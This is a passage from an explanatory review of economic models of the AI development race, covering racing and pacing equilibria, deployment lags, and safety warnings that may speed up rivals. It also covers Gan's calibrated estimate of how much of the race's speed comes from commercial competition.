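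Fudenberg and Koh then examine two complete plans of action. Under the racing profile, both firms go at full speed whatever has happened. Under the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader chooses its best response to a rival that is catching up. Firms that are level race if they are below the threshold, pace if they are on it, pause if they are a little above it, and race if they are far above it.

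| Effective hazard | In the example | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 5% to 10% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 10% a year | Pacing only |

The upper cutoff comes from the choice facing a leader whose rival will race no matter what. By pacing on the threshold, the leader avoids the hazard for as long as it stays in front, but it gives up (1 − *g*)*α* in growth, or 10% a year, and its rival doesn't slow down in return. Above 10%, the leader would still rather pace for a while, so it wouldn't stick to a plan of always racing. This argument applies only when one firm is ahead. A firm level with a rival that always races can't make anyone safer by slowing down, because the rival will cross the threshold anyway.

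The gap between the two cutoffs is (1 − *g*)*β*. If a rival's progress did not harm a firm, *β* would be zero, the middle region would disappear, and each firm would race or pace according to the danger alone. Rivalry therefore creates a range of danger in which the same two firms, with the same technology and risks, may either race or pace depending on what they expect of each other. At a hazard of 9% a year, the chance of catastrophe within ten years is 59% if they race and zero if they pace.

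Some executives' descriptions of their own position fit the middle region. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined.

Faster safety progress favors pacing, mainly because firms that pace then give up less speed. If *g* rises from one half to three quarters, the cutoffs in the example fall to 2.5% and 5% a year, and a constant hazard of 9% moves from the middle region into the region where only pacing is an equilibrium. When danger grows with distance from the threshold, faster safety progress also favors racing, because racing firms pull away from the threshold more slowly and so face less danger. Fudenberg and Koh show that the first effect is at least as strong if, as they assume, the hazard doesn't grow at an increasing rate. But if danger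 grows in proportion to distance and is mild enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Patience makes firms more willing to pace only if the danger grows as they move beyond the threshold. The worst of the danger then comes late in the race, and a firm that cares more about later profits gives it more weight. If the danger is constant, the discount rate has no effect on either cutoff. A company whose investors want quick returns may therefore be harder to draw into pacing, but that depends on how the danger grows, which is unknown.

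### Why a leader might wait for its rival

Suppose developer A is exactly on the safety threshold and one year of full-speed work ahead of developer B, with the hazard still at 9% a year. A could race forever, which is worth 3.45 years of its current profit. If A instead slowed to the pace of safety while B raced, B would catch up after two years.

A's gain from slowing down depends on what B does next. If both firms pace from then on, slowing is worth 3.70 to A, so waiting is the better choice. If B races regardless, A gives up its lead in exchange for two safe years and slowing is worth only 3.40, so A should race from the start.

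A one-sided pause can therefore fit the strategic account. A's technology and the danger are the same in both cases, and only A's expectation about B differs. The leader can slow down without an accident or a change in its goals, because it expects mutual restraint in return for giving up part of its lead.

B's sprint is part of the same equilibrium. While B is behind, its progress raises its profit without adding danger, because danger depends only on the leader's capability. If B slowed down, A would have to wait longer and would be less willing to keep waiting. B has to catch up before the two can pace together, though an outside observer might think it was exploiting A's caution.

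A won't wait for just any rival. In the example, if its lead is more than about 2.9 years of work, B needs nearly six years to catch up and A does better by racing forever. (Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold waits however long its lead is.)

Firms can also get too far above the threshold for a pause to be worthwhile. With the same numbers and a constant hazard, two evenly matched firms will pause if they are no more than about seven months of full-speed work above it, and the longest such pause lasts about 15 months. In this model, firms further above the threshold race out of self-interest, because they would lose too much growth by pausing and would still be exposed to the hazard for most of the pause.

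When the danger builds up gradually, a leader that is already above the threshold may sprint and then pause. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader races to a chosen distance, stops, and lets its rival catch up before safety arrives. The leader plans both the sprint and the stop from the start, so a company's sudden stop after a burst of speed doesn't necessarily mean that something surprised it.

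Roussel and colleagues explain a leader's pause differently. In their model, two states each choose between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state that is well ahead can pause and still expect to win, so its restraint doesn't rely on the other state holding back later. A large lead makes a pause more attractive in this model, whereas a large lead makes Fudenberg and Koh's leader wait longer. Stafford and Trager (2022) study states that can trade technology for restraint. They find that when the rewards of leadership are high, rivals avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

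The size of a developer's lead is therefore a poor test of whether its pause was strategic. How the pause ends may be a better test. A developer waiting for its rival to hold back should start racing again once it is clear that the rival won't, while one still fixing a fault in its own system should stay paused.

*Racing to Ruin* shows that a visible stop can also end a race when stopping is permanent. In the paper's model, the danger comes from developing the technology and disappears once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, no equilibrium takes them beyond a certain level of capability. At that level, a firm left racing alone would choose to stop too. Its rival knows this, so it can stop first without fear of being left behind.

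One of the paper's examples gives firms a share of a prize that depends on their relative capability. With moderate rivalry, a firm whose rival never started would stop at a capability of about 1.9, while two active competitors would stop at 3.5 at the latest, where the hazard is nearly twice as high. If firms learn of each other's stops only after a delay, each would prefer the other to stop first, and they may go past 3.5 or, if the delay is very long, never stop.

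### A race in which waiting protects nobody

Greater danger encourages restraint in both of these models. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which David Tan first posted in December 2025, it does not. Two players can each deploy AGI, and the first deployment ends the game. Deployment costs *I*. It succeeds with probability *π*, and the result is then worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S* and the leader the rest. If it fails, each player loses *D*. Their expected payoffs are

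leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The loss from a catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that deployment costs 10 and has an even chance of success, each player loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the follower gets nothing if the leader succeeds. For the leader, deploying is worth the risk only if success is worth at least 120. But leading is better than following whenever success is worth more than 20. If success is worth 60, for instance, the leader loses 30 on average and the follower loses 50.

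Both would be better off if neither deployed yet, but neither can rely on the other to wait. If both planned to wait until the value reached 120, each would gain by deploying just before the other, and the same reasoning applies at every lower value down to 20. The range from 20 to 120 is the suicide region. If the loss from a catastrophe doubles to 200, the lower end stays at 20 and the upper end rises to 220.

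Waiting is normally valuable because it lets a player avoid a bad bet. In this model, a player that stays out still suffers if its rival's system fails, so waiting gives it no protection. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive as long as the balance holds. With the same numbers and survival worth zero, a first strike would be worthwhile only above 120, and more destructive weapons would raise that threshold.

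Tan concludes that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race by itself and might even speed it up. Suppose each player in the example thinks its own system has a 50% chance of success and its rival's has a 40% chance. Deploying first then seems to avoid an expected loss of 10, which cancels the cost of deployment. The value above which leading is better therefore falls from 20 to zero. The more a player fears catastrophe, the stronger its motive to deploy first.

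Two strategic models thus give opposite forecasts of what developers do after learning that AI is more dangerous than they thought, because the models differ in whether a player can reduce the danger by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the leader can, because its own capability determines the hazard, whereas in Tan's model the rival deploys instead, with the same chance of failure. A disaster ruins both players in both models, so the shared catastrophe doesn't explain the difference. When a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model is level with a rival that always races, it can't reduce the danger by holding back either, and it races too.

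Deployment in Tan's model is also a single, irreversible step, so neither player can later reward the other's restraint. The winner takes nearly the whole prize. If the follower in the example kept about 45% of it instead, leading would not beat following until the value reached 220, the same point at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two players combined.

Tan's comparison of payoffs leaves out what both players would gain from deploying later and more safely. Tan assumes that more time for safety research makes success more likely, but compares leading and following at the same date, with the same chance of success. The omission is reasonable if the rival is certain to deploy now, but whether it will is in dispute.

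Competition between developers so far looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model than Tan's. Companies release one AI system after another, can see much of what their rivals release, and can come from behind, as Anthropic did in revenue. Tan's model describes a final stage in which one system decides the race permanently. A developer that believes this stage is close could behave as Tan predicts well before it arrives, so which model fits better depends partly on what developers believe about the prize.

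### More firms, unknown danger and safety work

All of these models have only two players. With a third, a leader that waits needs both rivals to hold back when they catch up, since either one could push the frontier past the threshold alone. Fudenberg and Koh argue that the limit in *Racing to Ruin* holds for any number of firms, provided that each firm sees immediately when another stops. Their reasoning is that the last firm would stop, so the one before it can stop, and so on back to the first. Half a dozen companies may not follow such a long chain of reasoning. In the three-developer model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where speeds are fixed in advance, rivals slow only part of the way when one developer holds back.

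The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also know exactly where the safety threshold is and how quickly danger grows beyond it. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, finds that countries can easily coordinate to stay below a climate threshold if they know where it lies and the benefits of avoiding catastrophe are high relative to the costs. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be doesn't change this, but uncertainty about where the threshold lies typically makes coordination collapse. AI developers have not agreed on a safety threshold, and may honestly disagree about whether they have passed one.

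Roussel and colleagues find that moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence widens the range of conditions in which states pause, because neither state can be sure that a sprint would win anything. Doubt about the danger of superintelligence can instead discourage a pause.

Finally, the model assumes that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. In reality, a company that pauses training can move staff and computing power to safety research, which would raise the threshold faster and shorten the wait. But each company could also leave that research to its rivals, and racing companies might give it too little computing power, so *g* could be lowest when the race is fastest. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. Without that figure, nobody can calculate which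 of Fudenberg and Koh's three regions today's developers are in.

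## How hidden progress and unexpected news enter the models

Developers often learn about each other late, from launches, leaks and safety reports, but in most of the models above, each firm sees its rival's progress as it happens. Game theorists can allow for late or incomplete news by giving each player private information. News then changes what a player believes about its rival or about the danger, and the player chooses its best response to the new belief. The player must have known that such news was possible, so this method doesn't cover events that nobody had imagined.

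### A lead that rivals can't see yet

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh extend their model of racing and pacing by adding a deployment lag. A firm's internal capability stays hidden for a fixed time before the firm deploys it. Until deployment, the new capability brings neither profit nor danger.

The lag gives a firm time to cheat. Suppose both firms have been pacing, safety advances half as fast as a racing firm, and the lag is one year. A firm that secretly starts to race is six months of full-speed work ahead by the time its rival finds out. The rival then races too, but it never closes the gap because both firms are now moving at full speed. The firm that cheated earns extra profit from its lead until a catastrophe ends the contest.

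In the last section's example, with a constant hazard of 9% a year, pacing is worth 4 years of current profit. Cheating is worth 3.45 if the rival notices at once, 3.60 if it takes a year to notice, and 4 if it takes about six years, so pacing can last only if the rival would notice within about six years. That limit falls to about ten and a half months at a hazard of 6% a year, and to five months at 5.5%.

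Below 5%, no lag is short enough for firms to pace, because they prefer to race together. From 10% upwards, firms can pace however long the lag is, because racing is so dangerous that a firm gains nothing by it even if its rival keeps pacing forever. Pacing therefore doesn't depend on a threat to retaliate. Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so prompt disclosure can make pacing possible but can't guarantee it.

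If developers hold new models back for a few months, that lag would rule out pacing under these numbers only when the hazard is barely above 5%. But the numbers are invented, and if progress, danger and discounting all ran ten times faster, the six-year limit would shrink to about seven months.

The theoretical model's assumption that an AI system is harmless and useless until its developer deploys it is also doubtful. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. If such agents are already dangerous, a developer that cheats takes on the danger before it earns anything, so cheating is less attractive than in the theoretical model. If the agents speed up research, the developer's hidden lead grows faster and cheating is more attractive.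 Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could in effect shorten the lag by revealing progress before release.

The threat to retaliate also works only if firms can tell cheating from luck. In the model, a firm's capability is exactly the sum of its past speeds, so an unexpectedly strong rival must have cheated. A real developer could keep to an agreed pace and still find that its new AI system was much stronger than planned. This capability jump would look like cheating to a rival. If the rival went back to full speed in response, it would be making a strategic decision triggered by a jump that no one had foreseen.

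### When it helps to know more about a rival

Revealing progress doesn't always make a race safer. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study two states competing for a dangerous military technology. As in *Racing to the Precipice*, each state trades safety for performance, but here the better performer doesn't always win. If the states' performances are *k*A and *k*B, A wins with probability

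1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*A − *k*B))).

The decisiveness of the race, *m*, is how much a small lead counts compared with luck. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50.

Public knowledge again makes distant rivals more careful and close rivals less careful, and which effect is larger depends on decisiveness (*m*). In a simulation with strong enmity (0.9) and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when *m* is above 6.

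Luck changes behaviour most in close races. As luck matters more, cutting safety adds less to a state's chance of winning, so two states that know they are level quickly become more careful. If capabilities are secret, much of the danger comes from weak states that take risks because they expect to be behind, and their behaviour changes more slowly as luck matters more. As in the earlier model, states that don't know even their own capability are at least as safe as states that know only their own.

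Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's carelessness contribute to a disaster. This lowers safety regardless of what the states know, because each state gets less of the benefit from its own care. When states have no information, enmity is at its maximum, and the winner and loser contribute equally to the risk, states choose half as much safety as when only the winner's precautions count.

The paper illustrates its results with Cold War cases. The United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress. After the surprise launch of Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave the delayed American programme priority, and the country launched a satellite four months later. In the missile race, by contrast, the Soviet Union exaggerated its strength without proving it. The US Air Force believed the country was far behind, and the United States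 built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by credibly sharing its capabilities. But the United States kept building after it learned that it was ahead, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. This fits poorly with the model's prediction that states compete less when they know they are far apart in capability. Missile counts are also a poor measure of how carefully a country develops missiles.

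News can change decisiveness, the degree to which extra effort raises the chance of success. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 scientists had narrowed the range enough for the United States to forecast when it could have a bomb. Extra effort seemed much more likely to bring success, and Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the race became riskier as a result. A discovery that some training method works reliably could make the AI race riskier in the same way, even if developers learned nothing about who was ahead.

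Firms can also be unsure of a rival's intentions. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks the other may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria. Faster news about a rival's stop can at first make matters worse, because a firm that expects to hear quickly can wait for proof that its rival has stopped instead of stopping first, and if both wait, neither stops. Only very fast news makes early stopping an equilibrium again.

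### A safety warning as news about progress

A warning about danger can also reveal how advanced a developer's research is. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this with two laboratories. Laboratory A tests a model and privately learns whether there is verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, how far its own research has progressed, and what it would cost to report the danger. It can publish a warning only if it has this evidence, but it can also stay silent.

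Defenders who see a warning take precautions, such as patching vulnerable software. Laboratory B, the rival, sees only whether A has issued a warning. It then either keeps its planned pace or accelerates, for example by starting a training run earlier.

The warning proves that the danger is real but doesn't describe A's progress. B can still treat it as evidence that A's project is advanced, because advanced projects are more likely to produce dangerous findings. Proof of danger makes it riskier for B to accelerate, while evidence of A's progress makes catching up more valuable, if B still can. B accelerates if the value of catching up outweighs the cost and the risk.

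Some invented numbers show how B reasons. Imagine 2,000 cases in which A tests a model:

| | A is advanced | A is not advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Tests find a danger | 240 | 160 |
| Tests find no danger | 160 | 1,440 |

Before any news, B thinks there is a 20% chance that A is advanced, since A is advanced in 400 of the 2,000 cases. Suppose catching up is worth 10 to B if A is advanced and nothing otherwise. B loses 3 if it accelerates, plus another 2 if the danger is real, which it is in one case out of five. On average, B would gain 2 and lose 3.4 by accelerating, so it keeps to its plan.

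If the law forced A to publish every dangerous finding, the chance that A is advanced would rise to 60% (240 in 400) after a warning. B would then expect to gain 6 and lose 5, so it would accelerate. B breaks even when the chance that A is advanced is 50%.

But A can choose to stay silent. Suppose a warning is worth 2 to A, because the defenders' precautions protect A as well, and reporting reduces A's payoff by an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. If B accelerates, A loses 2 when A is advanced and 1 when it isn't, because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead.

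Suppose B never accelerated after a warning. A would then warn whenever reporting cost less than 2, which is a quarter of the time. Advanced laboratories would send 60 warnings and others would send 40, so after a warning B would be 60% sure that A was advanced, and B would want to accelerate. If B always accelerated after a warning, advanced laboratories would gain nothing by warning, so they would all stay silent. All 20 warnings would then come from laboratories that weren't advanced, so B would have no reason to accelerate.

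The equilibrium lies between the two, with B accelerating after half of all warnings. An advanced laboratory then expects to lose 1 from B's response, so it warns if reporting costs less than 1, which happens one time in eight. A less advanced laboratory expects to lose 0.5 and warns if the cost is below 1.5, or three times in sixteen. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a laboratory that warns is advanced:

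(0.6 × 0.125)/(0.6 × 0.125 + 0.4 × 0.1875) = 50%.

At 50%, B is indifferent, so it is willing to accelerate only some of the time. Companies don't literally choose at random, but Ding finds a similar pattern when rivals differ in how burdensome acceleration would be for them. A rival with spare computing power might accelerate after a warning that another would ignore.

### Why rewarding warnings can speed up the race

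Now suppose a government pays A for each warning. In the example, the payments have these effects:

| Payment per warning | Warnings | Share from advanced laboratories | Chance that B accelerates after a warning | Number of accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50% | 50% | 30 |
| 1 | 90 | 50% | 75% | about 68 |
| 2 | 120 | 50% | 100% | 120 |

If B's behaviour stayed the same, the payment would increase reporting proportionally more among advanced laboratories, because so few of them reported before. Because a warning would then be a stronger sign of progress, B accelerates more often, which discourages advanced laboratories from reporting until they again send half of the warnings. A payment of 2 doubles the number of warnings and quadruples the number of accelerations. An official who checked only whether the warnings were accurate, or how advanced their senders were, would notice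 no change.

In Ding's model, voluntary warnings still reduce the risk of an accident if A's only reason to warn is to prevent one. A would suffer from the accident too, so it would report only if the precautions outweighed the extra danger from B's acceleration. A payment removes this guarantee. In one of Ding's numerical examples, a moderate payment almost doubles the reduction in risk, while a payment about two and a half times as large eliminates the reduction.

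Publicity is also a reward. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". If he was right, the guarantee wouldn't apply to that warning, because Anthropic would have had something to gain from it besides preventing an accident.

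A confidential reporting channel can reduce the problem. In another of Ding's examples, A can also report privately to a smaller group of defenders, and the chance that a public warning makes B accelerate falls from 61% to 8%. If B accelerated more often than that, every advanced laboratory would report privately, and public warnings would no longer signal progress.

### Why a surprise does not rule out strategy

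The same warning can have the opposite effect if circumstances change slightly. If proof of danger added 3 to B's costs instead of 2, B would gain from accelerating only if it were more than 60% sure that A was advanced, and no warning could make it that sure. If A's lead were too large to close, evidence of progress would discourage B. Accidents can also either slow rivals or speed them up. Choi and colleagues show that a rival's failure can keep a firm with similar technology out of the market, but an accident that reveals an unexpectedly capable system could persuade a rival to hurry.

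An unexpected event just before a decision is weak evidence against the strategic account, because the developer may have reacted either to the event itself or to what it revealed about a rival. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI researchers heard rumours around the start of September 2026 that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous problems in mathematics. The company set a new internal model to work on the remaining problems and announced a solution to one of them a week later. The rumours were unexpected, and OpenAI was responding to other people's progress. But it was choosing a task for a model it already had, so the episode doesn't show that it trained models faster or tested them less.

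The response to the Mythos announcement is harder to interpret. OpenAI soon expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools, but it had been running that programme since February. Giving defenders wider access also doesn't show that research sped up. Ding says that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

Comparing compulsory and voluntary reports would be a better test. In the example above, B accelerates after every compulsory report but after only half of the voluntary ones, although both kinds prove the same danger. A rival that cared only about the danger would respond to both the same way. The comparison would be fair only if the reporting rule didn't change which tests developers ran, since a company that must publish dangerous findings may stop looking for them.

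## How much of the speed one calibrated model assigns to competition

The models so far show the direction of rivalry's effect on developers, but their numbers are mostly invented, so they can't show its size. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate the size in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the paper's main scenario, three competing developers take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximizes their combined profit, they would take 69 months. Gan attributes most of the difference to the contest for commercial leadership.

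### The parts of the model

Each developer in the model divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5%. The developer chooses the share for capability research once and keeps to it, and customers get the rest. At full speed, capability research gets 50% and customers get 45%. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers choose.

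Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. It grows at the speed

*φ*(*F*) × √(*xK*),

where *K* is the developer's computing power, *x* is the share that goes to capability research, and *φ*(*F*) is how productive research is with AI of that capability. Research is ten times as productive at the end as at the start, so progress accelerates: the first half of the journey takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Because of the square root, cutting research slows things less than one might expect. A developer that halves its research share finishes in 22 months instead of 18, partly because it does more of the work later, when it has more chips.

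Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces the hazard at every later moment. The hazard is

(*h* + *k* × speed) × exp(−*S*).

Here *h* is the state hazard of having a model of a given capability, and *k* is the step hazard of each further advance. A year of safety research multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36. Slowing down therefore means reaching each level of capability with more safety knowledge but spending longer exposed to the danger at that level. The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the total hazard over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). At full speed *H* is 1.39, so the chance is 75%.

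In the model, a catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them have at stake. Otherwise, each developer keeps a business of equal value, and one also wins a prize representing commercial leadership, which makes up half of the industry's total value. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by exp(*κ*), where *κ* is the contest sensitivity. With *κ* at 0.075, a developer one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three are level.

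### The value of a month

Gan calls the hazard that developers avoid by taking one month longer the value of a month. If *T* is the time they take, its formula is

*V*(*x*) = *H*′(*x*)/(−*T*′(*x*)),

or the hazard added by a little more research, divided by the months it saves. At a 50% research share *V* is 8.3% a month. One more month would thus lower cumulative hazard by about 0.083, which would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to roughly 73%.

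The hurdle is how much a month has to be worth before a developer will accept the delay. Suppose one of the three developers slows down by a month and the others don't. Its profits arrive a month later, which costs it 0.25% of their value at a discount rate of 3% a year. Its chance of winning the prize also falls, which costs another 2.5%. In return it gets only a third of the value of a month, because its own work causes only a third of the industry's hazard. So it will wait only if a month is worth at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. In general,

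hurdle = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. Discounting supplies 0.25 points of the 8.3, and the hazard externality, which is each developer's neglect of the danger it creates for the others, supplies 0.5. The contest supplies the remaining 7.5.

Under a common rule everyone slows down together, so nobody loses ground and the whole hazard falls. The hurdle is then only the discount rate. In the main scenario a month is worth less when research is slower, so a lower hurdle leads to a lower research share:

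| | Hurdle (a month) | Research share | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest but no hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 | 33% |
| Hazard externality but no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The common rule nearly halts capability research, and growth in computing power eventually brings the developers to the finish. The rule does not include the public's losses from a catastrophe or its gains from better AI. If the rule can delay the finish by at most a year, the best research share is 7.7% and the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

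### Why the contest's share depends on the order

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the 69-percentage-point gap between racing and the common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest accounts for 65% of the gap when averaged over the two orders.

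The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. The hazard externality alone would triple the common rule's hurdle, the contest alone would multiply it by 11, and together they multiply it by 33. Whichever force is removed first also gets credit for amplifying the other. Neither 91% nor 39% is the true share, and the average is a convention for dividing a joint effect.

The attribution also depends on how dangerous full speed is, because more competition is needed to explain why developers don't slow down when the danger is greater. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. The contest then closes 69% of the gap if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second, for an average of 44%, so the hazard externality explains more than half. A month of delay is worth only 1.7% here, and discounting and the hazard externality account for 0.75 percentage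 points of that.

### What would slow the race in the model

One developer slowing down alone reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a rule that applies to all three. If one developer cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that all three could achieve together. In the main scenario, rivals barely respond when one developer slows down slightly, and they would speed up if the prize were smaller.

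The number of developers has a large effect. Two developers would put 11% of their computing power into research and take about 28 months, while four would put in 95%, the most the model allows. Each additional developer brings its own computing power in this model, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool among the developers.

Open source would slow developers to the pace of the common rule if every developer published its capability findings immediately. They would all work from the same frontier, so nobody could get ahead. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's AI models, so that developer would face the full hazard its research added. In practice, developers release findings late and incompletely, and the releases reach foreign rivals too. In the model, research is also free. If it cost developers revenue, each would be tempted to leave it to the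 others, and progress could be slower than under the common rule.

The White House accord of September 2026 provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it leaves every term in the hurdle unchanged and developers race as before. Audits could still make them do more safety work. If every developer had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also governed research. Developers would respond by raising research's share of computing power from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. This response is probably exaggerated, because the model doesn't count income from customers during the race, which real companies depend on.

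The model gives audits no way to affect speed, so its result that the accord doesn't slow the race is close to an assumption. Real auditors might delay a release or, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, reveal hidden progress.

### Competition as the remainder

Gan doesn't measure the contest sensitivity in any market. The paper assumes that racing developers put 50% of their computing power into research, then picks the *κ* that makes them do so. Rearranging the hurdle formula gives

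*κπ* = (*V* − *Nr*)/(*N* − 1).

The contest's contribution is therefore whatever remains of the 8.3% after subtracting the 0.75 from discounting and the hazard externality. Gan acknowledges that the choice of target largely determines the contest's share of the hurdle. The calculation shows that, under the paper's assumptions, discounting and the hazard externality can't explain a 50% share, but it doesn't show that competition accounts for the rest.

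A developer might use half of its computing power for research because it thinks the danger is small, or because a better product would earn more even without rivals. The fitted *κ* would count both reasons as competition. In the companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) infers from Anthropic's registration statement for its share sale that the company sells less computing power than customers would buy so that it can keep more for research. This suggests that Anthropic values research more than the revenue it gives up. Staying ahead of rivals may be part of the reason, but a monopolist could make the same choice.

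The result depends heavily on how impatient developers are. If they discount the future at 30% a year, as in Fudenberg and Koh's example, instead of 3%, discounting and the hazard externality account for 7.5 points of the hurdle and the contest for only about 0.75. This reverses the two contributions, although developers behave exactly as before. The common rule would also be faster, at a little over three years instead of almost six.

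The paper's robustness checks can't settle this. When Gan varies the inputs one at a time, removing the contest first closes between 69% and 96% of the gap. But most of these checks choose a new *κ* each time to keep developers' research share at 50%, which again assigns the remainder to the contest. The checks that change *κ* itself show that the speed of the race depends heavily on its value, which nobody has measured. Halving *κ* cuts the research share to 8% and stretches the race to 29 months, while doubling it pushes the share to the 95% maximum.

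The model may also leave out some competition. It takes the growth of computing power as given, both in the race and under the common rule, so the comparison excludes any chips that developers buy to keep up with one another. Like the earlier models with fixed plans, it also leaves out surprises, so the 91% is not a share of everything that drives developers.

### Where the inputs come from

Four of the main inputs come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They are the 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe, the three companies, and the 40% chance of catastrophe under regulation. The group offers its figures "for the sake of example" and says it is "highly uncertain" about how fast this period would go. Its 40% refers to a system in which outside assessors judge each company's risk and the government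 caps it. Gan instead applies the figure to a 12-month pause at the start, and uses it to work out how effective safety research is. If safety research achieved nothing, waiting would only add danger, and even the common rule wouldn't slow developers down.

The 50% research share is an assumption Gan lists in the companion paper, not part of that example. It is reasonable for 2025, when OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and running its products, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research that year and $2.7 billion on running its models, or about 60% on research, though it calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's computing costs went to something other than serving paying customers, but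 that share includes free users and internal use as well as research.

All of these figures describe the years before the period in the model, so the calibration assumes that developers will divide their computing power in that far more dangerous period much as they do now. The AI Futures Project team's median forecasts for its first milestone run from 2027 to 2030, but such forecasts are fragile. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the group's forecasting model has 33 parameters and that changing one could move the milestone from 2028 to 2049.

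### Where no contest fits

For some plausible inputs, no value of *κ* makes developers choose a 50% research share. One such input is a period shorter than about 13 months, and the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the period's length range from 9 to 18 months. A shorter period packs the same total danger into fewer months, so each extra month of exposure adds more hazard. At 50% research, the extra safety knowledge from a month of delay removes about 11 points of hazard whether the period lasts 9 months or 18, but the longer exposure adds back 6.4 points in the 9-month case and only 2.6 in the 18-month case. With a 9-month period, a developer whose rivals choose 50% does better either by almost stopping or by racing as hard as it can.

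The fit also fails if a year's pause would leave the chance of catastrophe above about 49% rather than at 40%, or if state hazard makes up more than about 79% of the total. Competition can still matter when the fit fails. If *κ* stays at 0.075 in a 9-month race, developers put 95% into research, and removing the contest first still closes 91% of the gap.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, however, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push developers past 50% research without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though Gan argues that the chance should be higher for a period of full-speed development than in general estimates of AI risk. Even so, a developer that privately believes the danger is 10% would race in this model without any prize for leading.

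### What an estimate would require

The most useful missing figure is an estimate of contest sensitivity, *κ*, that doesn't come from the developers' own research shares. Researchers could get one from sales records by measuring how much business a developer gains for each month that it is ahead. But a leader may also be a better-run company, so the best cases would be those where an outside event, such as a late delivery of chips, puts one developer behind. Researchers could then use the measured *κ* and prize to predict a research share. If the model predicted 10% and developers chose 50%, the contest would leave 40 percentage points unexplained.

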